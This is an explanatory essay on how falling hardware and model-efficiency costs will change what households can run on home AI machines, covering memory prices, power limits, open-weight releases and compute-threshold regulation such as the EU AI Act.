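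Several manufacturers plan to open new factories in 2027, but TrendForce expects construction and equipment installation to delay any meaningful increase in output until the second half of that year. It expects substantial output only in 2028.

Even a large fall in price might only undo the recent rise. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4%. The average price per unit of memory had therefore risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69/1.04), and would have to fall by 78% to return to it. So a household's money could easily buy no more memory in 2029 than it did in 2025.

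### More capable models on the same machine

Owners also benefit when developers make better models of the same size. This gain multiplies with the gain from hardware, because one raises the number of operations a dollar buys and the other lowers the number of operations a task needs:

gain in work per dollar = gain in operations per dollar × reduction in operations per task

If a new machine does twice as many operations per dollar and a new model needs a third as many operations to produce the same answer, the owner gets six times as many answers per dollar.

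In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated the threefold yearly gain from better methods by taking the fall in the prices of open-weight models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They used open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 because any company can offer these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Saad-Falcon and colleagues held the hardware constant and measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency over two years, from 2023 to 2025.

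If models improved threefold a year, the gain over five years would be 243-fold. With hardware four times as fast, a new computer would do about 1,000 times as much work per dollar. A household that kept its 2026 computer would miss only the fourfold hardware gain, because the rest would come from better models.

For a home machine, the number of parameters a given ability requires matters more. The study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* mentioned earlier found that this number halved about every three and a half months. That can't go on for long, because five years at that rate would shrink GLM 5.2 from 744 billion parameters to about 5 million. A model that small would take up less space than a typical song file and could hold at most a tiny fraction of the original's knowledge.

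If the number of parameters needed for a given ability instead halved only once a year, a model would need 1/32 as many after five years. The 60-billion-parameter model that fits on the 2031 card would then be as capable as a model with about 2 trillion parameters today. Even with no improvement in hardware, a 40-billion-parameter model would match one with 1.3 trillion today, which is more than Meta's Muse Spark Open has.

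There is too little evidence from 2026 to show whether the pace is holding. Prices in Zhu's data did not fall in the first half of the year, which could reflect a slowdown, but prices can stay up for other reasons. Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model outperformed a much larger predecessor mostly in coding rather than knowledge, so skills may be easier to fit into a small model than facts. If so, a home machine in 2031 might write code as well as the best open models of 2026 but need to look up more facts.

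### Power, heat and supply

A standard American household circuit supplies 15 amps at 120 volts, or 1,800 watts, but electricians usually allow only 80% of that, or 1,440 watts, for equipment that runs for hours. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, so two of them and the rest of the PC would use up the whole circuit. European sockets can supply about twice as much. One of NVIDIA's large AI server racks draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as 80 American circuits.

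Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. A computer drawing 1,440 watts warms a room about as much as an electric heater, which may be welcome in winter but adds to the cost of air conditioning in summer. Running it continuously for a year would cost about $2,100 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Power could also rule out the faster projection. Epoch AI cites a 2019 study of more than 4,000 GPUs, which found that FLOP/s per watt doubles every three to four years. At that rate, efficiency would rise 6- to 10-fold in ten years, while the projected speed rises 17-fold. A card that fast would draw about 950 to 1,700 watts. A household could limit the card's power and lose less speed than these figures suggest, because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model generates text for one person.

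Manufacturers may also choose to sell to data centres first. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) says that NVIDIA is "purportedly" allocating memory to the products that earn the most per gigabyte. Windows Central reported rumours that the company would cut production of GeForce gaming cards by up to 40% in early 2026. Neither claim is confirmed, but TechSpot found the RTX 5090 so scarce by November that the RTX 5080 had in effect become NVIDIA's top gaming card. Higher prices give manufacturers an incentive to favour data centres. At launch, the RTX 5090 cost $62 per gigabyte of memory, while a B200 data-centre chip costs about $208. But the RTX 5090 now costs $6,599, or $206 per gigabyte, so home buyers pay nearly the data-centre rate.

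The least predictable limit is whether developers will keep releasing open weights. If they stopped now, people could keep running and modifying the models they had, but better hardware would only slowly let them run larger ones. Even in quantised form, Muse Spark Open takes up about 493 gigabytes. If memory at a given price doubles every eight years, a desktop at the DGX Spark's price couldn't hold it for nearly 16 years. Faster progress for households depends on someone training new models that do more with less memory and giving them away.

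### Why cheaper AI can widen the lead

Falling costs make it likely that somebody could train such models even if the leading companies stopped releasing theirs. But Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the same fall in costs lets the biggest spenders move further ahead. They treat an AI model's performance as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and training methods turn operations into performance. An improvement in either has two consequences:

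- More people can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect.
- Everyone gets higher performance for a given budget, which it calls the performance effect.

Suppose training a model with a new ability costs $100 million, and efficiency then improves tenfold. A company with $10 million can now train that model, but a company with $100 million can train one that would previously have cost $1 billion, and may find abilities that nobody has seen yet.

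Good evidence supports the first half of the argument. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second half depends on large companies continuing to spend more, and so far they have. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, which is a 1,000-fold increase over five years. At Epoch AI's rate, cheaper hardware would account for only a factor of 4, and the remaining factor of about 250 would have to come mainly from larger budgets. Large companies may also keep their best training methods secret.

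The same reasoning applies to a household that only runs models. Its machine will do things in 2031 that required a data centre in 2026, but data centre operators will have the same improved chips and methods, and far more money to spend on them.

How much the lead of rented AI systems over home machines matters depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger computer adds almost nothing. If sorting email or transcribing speech has a similar ceiling, a home machine will eventually do it about as well as anything people can rent. A small lead matters much more where AI systems compete directly. Someone who trades shares against a slightly better model may lose consistently, even if their own model is very good by the standards of a few years earlier.

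### Rules that apply only to large data centres

Some AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. No household will reach that threshold with a single graphics card. An RTX 5090 running at its 32-bit peak would need about 3,000 years, and even the 2036 card in the faster projection would need 180.

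But a household can use a model without training it. A rule that covers only large data centres would not affect someone who downloads a capable model and runs it on a gaming PC, whether they use it to organise their photos or to look for weaknesses in other people's computers.

It will also get easier to train models below any fixed threshold. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. If language models improved at that rate for five years, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^23. At peak speed, one RTX 5090 would still need 30 years to do that, but 1,000 of them, which a small company could own, could do it in 11 days if they worked together efficiently.

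Pilz and colleagues reply that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in models from the largest spenders, because those abilities are likely to require high performance. Governments can therefore deal with the most severe risks by supervising a few large companies, "at least for a time". They could require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and share the results. If a company finds that its model can break into common software, it could use the model to help fix the weaknesses before cheaper models can exploit them.

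This works only if enough time passes between an AI capability's first appearance and its spread to home machines. If the models that run on gaming cards trail the best models by about a year, governments and companies have about that long to prepare. That may be enough to patch widely used software, though many people install updates late or never. It would help much less against biological weapons, where Pilz and colleagues think attackers may have a lasting advantage even over defenders with better AI.

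A developer can also cut the time to almost nothing by publishing a leading model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Rules for large data centres therefore affect home AI most if they require testing before release. Once people have downloaded the model, a government would have to police millions of private computers to control how they use it.
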